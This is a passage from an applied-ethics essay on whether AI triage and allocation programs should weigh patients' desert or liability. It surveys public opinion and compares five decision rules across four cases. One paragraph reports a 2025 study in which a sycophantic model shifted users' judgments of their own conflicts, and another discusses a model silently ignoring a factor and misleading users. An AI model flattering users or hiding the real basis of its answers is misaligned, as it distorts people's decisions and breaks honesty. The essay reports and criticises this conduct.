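
Ignoring desert is a contested moral position. A program that ignored patients' bad habits would go against the views of most people in Chan and colleagues' kidney survey, but counting those habits would go against the views of the rest, so neither choice is neutral. But a rule of equal treatment doesn't have to deny that desert exists. For example, a school that fills its places by lottery isn't claiming that all the children work equally hard.

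The arguments about machines also depend on circumstances that could change. A program might one day have verified court records, legal authority and a working appeals process. It might then apply desert more fairly than a paramedic who favors a driver because he looks like her brother. The remaining objections would also apply to people, such as the objection that a crime should not affect who gets an ambulance if the person has already served the sentence for it.

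McMahan's point about numbers makes ignoring liability harder to defend. If a guard could save a shopkeeper only by killing the three gunmen attacking her, a program that only counts lives would recommend letting her die. The worries about error and authority are weaker here, because the guard can see who is shooting and isn't punishing anyone. The program still needs safeguards against false descriptions, since a gunman could phone in and claim that the shopkeeper is the attacker.

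Another objection is that ignoring desert without saying so may be dishonest. Suppose a user asks who should have gone first, and the model answers that the driver should have, because he was the worst hurt. If the model ignored his drinking without saying so, the user may think that it considered the drinking and found it unimportant. Askell and colleagues want Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the actual reasons for its answer, and they consider it dishonest to be deliberately vague to avoid controversy. They also want Claude to be wary of nudging people towards its own views, because it talks to so many people.

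There is evidence that such nudges work. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. The model's sycophancy affected how they judged the conflict and what they intended to do about it. An advising model could avoid misleading people by saying that it is ranking the patients by need and explaining who would go first if fault counted.

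### What the public wants

People mostly want machines to ignore personal traits, but they are divided about conduct. Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain questions like those in the Moral Machine. When one group had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. When another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent did so. A later study used a more neutral description of equal treatment, and 84.7 per cent still wanted self-driving cars to ignore social status. But 53.1 per cent wanted the cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

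Awad and colleagues replied that the original wording had favoured equality, because only the other two options contained the word "kill". They pointed out that the new description reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They also published results from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who set a slider for each factor, with equality in the middle. The middle was the most common setting for sex, fitness and status, but not for whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the result.

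Both methods suggest that many people want lawfulness to count even when they can choose to treat everyone equally. As with the Moral Machine's law factor, this is better evidence about liability than about desert. Neither survey included questions about convicted offenders as a separate group.

*American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that 92.6 per cent of the 203 Americans surveyed would rather have a medical professional than an AI system decide who is treated first in triage. The sample was small, but the margin is far too large to be chance. The same respondents thought that human staff were more likely than AI to make culturally biased decisions. In *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care*, one participant in a group discussion instead suggested leaving the choice to AI to avoid bias.

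Nobody seems to have asked the public directly whether a machine should ignore guilt that a doctor may take into account.

### Five rules and four cases

A developer could give an allocation system one of five rules:

1. Strict equality gives everyone a weight of 1 and chooses the largest total gain.
2. A desert-weighted rule does the same, but gives anyone who has done serious wrong a weight of 0.5.
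3. A liability-only rule keeps every weight at 1 but puts unavoidable harm on the person responsible for the threat.
4. The system follows the institution's protocol.
5. The system chooses at random or refers the case to a human.

The ambulance case is familiar, but the other three need a few details. The prisoner is serving a sentence for an old robbery and would benefit slightly more from a liver transplant than another patient would. The wounded enemy is dying and can no longer fight, and he didn't wound the comrade beside him, who is less badly hurt. The attackers are the three gunmen.

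| Rule | Ambulance | Organ | Wounded enemy | Attackers still shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | Driver | Prisoner | Enemy | Let the shopkeeper die |
| Desert-weighted | Pedestrian | Other patient | Comrade, if fighting for the enemy's side was a serious wrong | Let the shopkeeper die |
| Liability only | Pedestrian | Prisoner | Enemy | Stop the attackers |
| Institution's protocol | Driver, if his need is most urgent | Prisoner | Enemy | Stop the attackers, under normal police rules |
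| Randomise or refer | Anyone, or the crew decides | Either, or the committee decides | Either, or the surgeon decides | The guard decides |

No two rules agree on all four cases. Desert and liability both favour the pedestrian, but they give different answers about the prisoner, because his robbery didn't cause anyone's liver disease. The desert-weighted rule also fails in the shooting, since three attackers at half weight still outweigh the one shopkeeper.

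Following the protocol gives reasonable answers in all four cases, but only because the protocols themselves are reasonable. A program that followed the Israeli Medical Association's rules would have ranked an attacker behind his victims in November 2015 and might have ranked him first a month later. In Homs in 2011, a program that followed the health authority's orders would have reported wounded rebels. A system that follows protocols therefore needs some limits that its institution can't remove.

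Random choice saves fewer lives when patients' needs differ. An equal lottery between the three crash victims would save about 15 fewer lives per hundred crashes than always choosing the driver. Broome would give people with stronger claims better chances, but a lottery weighted by the patients' expected gains would still save about 12 fewer. The public seems to share this concern. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, a survey of 763 people in the UK, about half would toss a coin between patients with a 49 and a 51 per cent chance of survival, but large majorities preferred the patient with better odds when the gap was wider.

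Referring only the near-ties to a human would take less staff time. In the calculation with 10,000 choices, the two gains are within five points of each other about 975 times, and a wrong choice in one of these loses at most five points. Askell and colleagues advise Claude to raise concerns before a task begins rather than abandon it midway, so a hospital should decide in advance which cases the program will refer. It should also decide what the human will see, because a dispatcher who sees the word "offender" on her screen may use the label that the program was designed to ignore.
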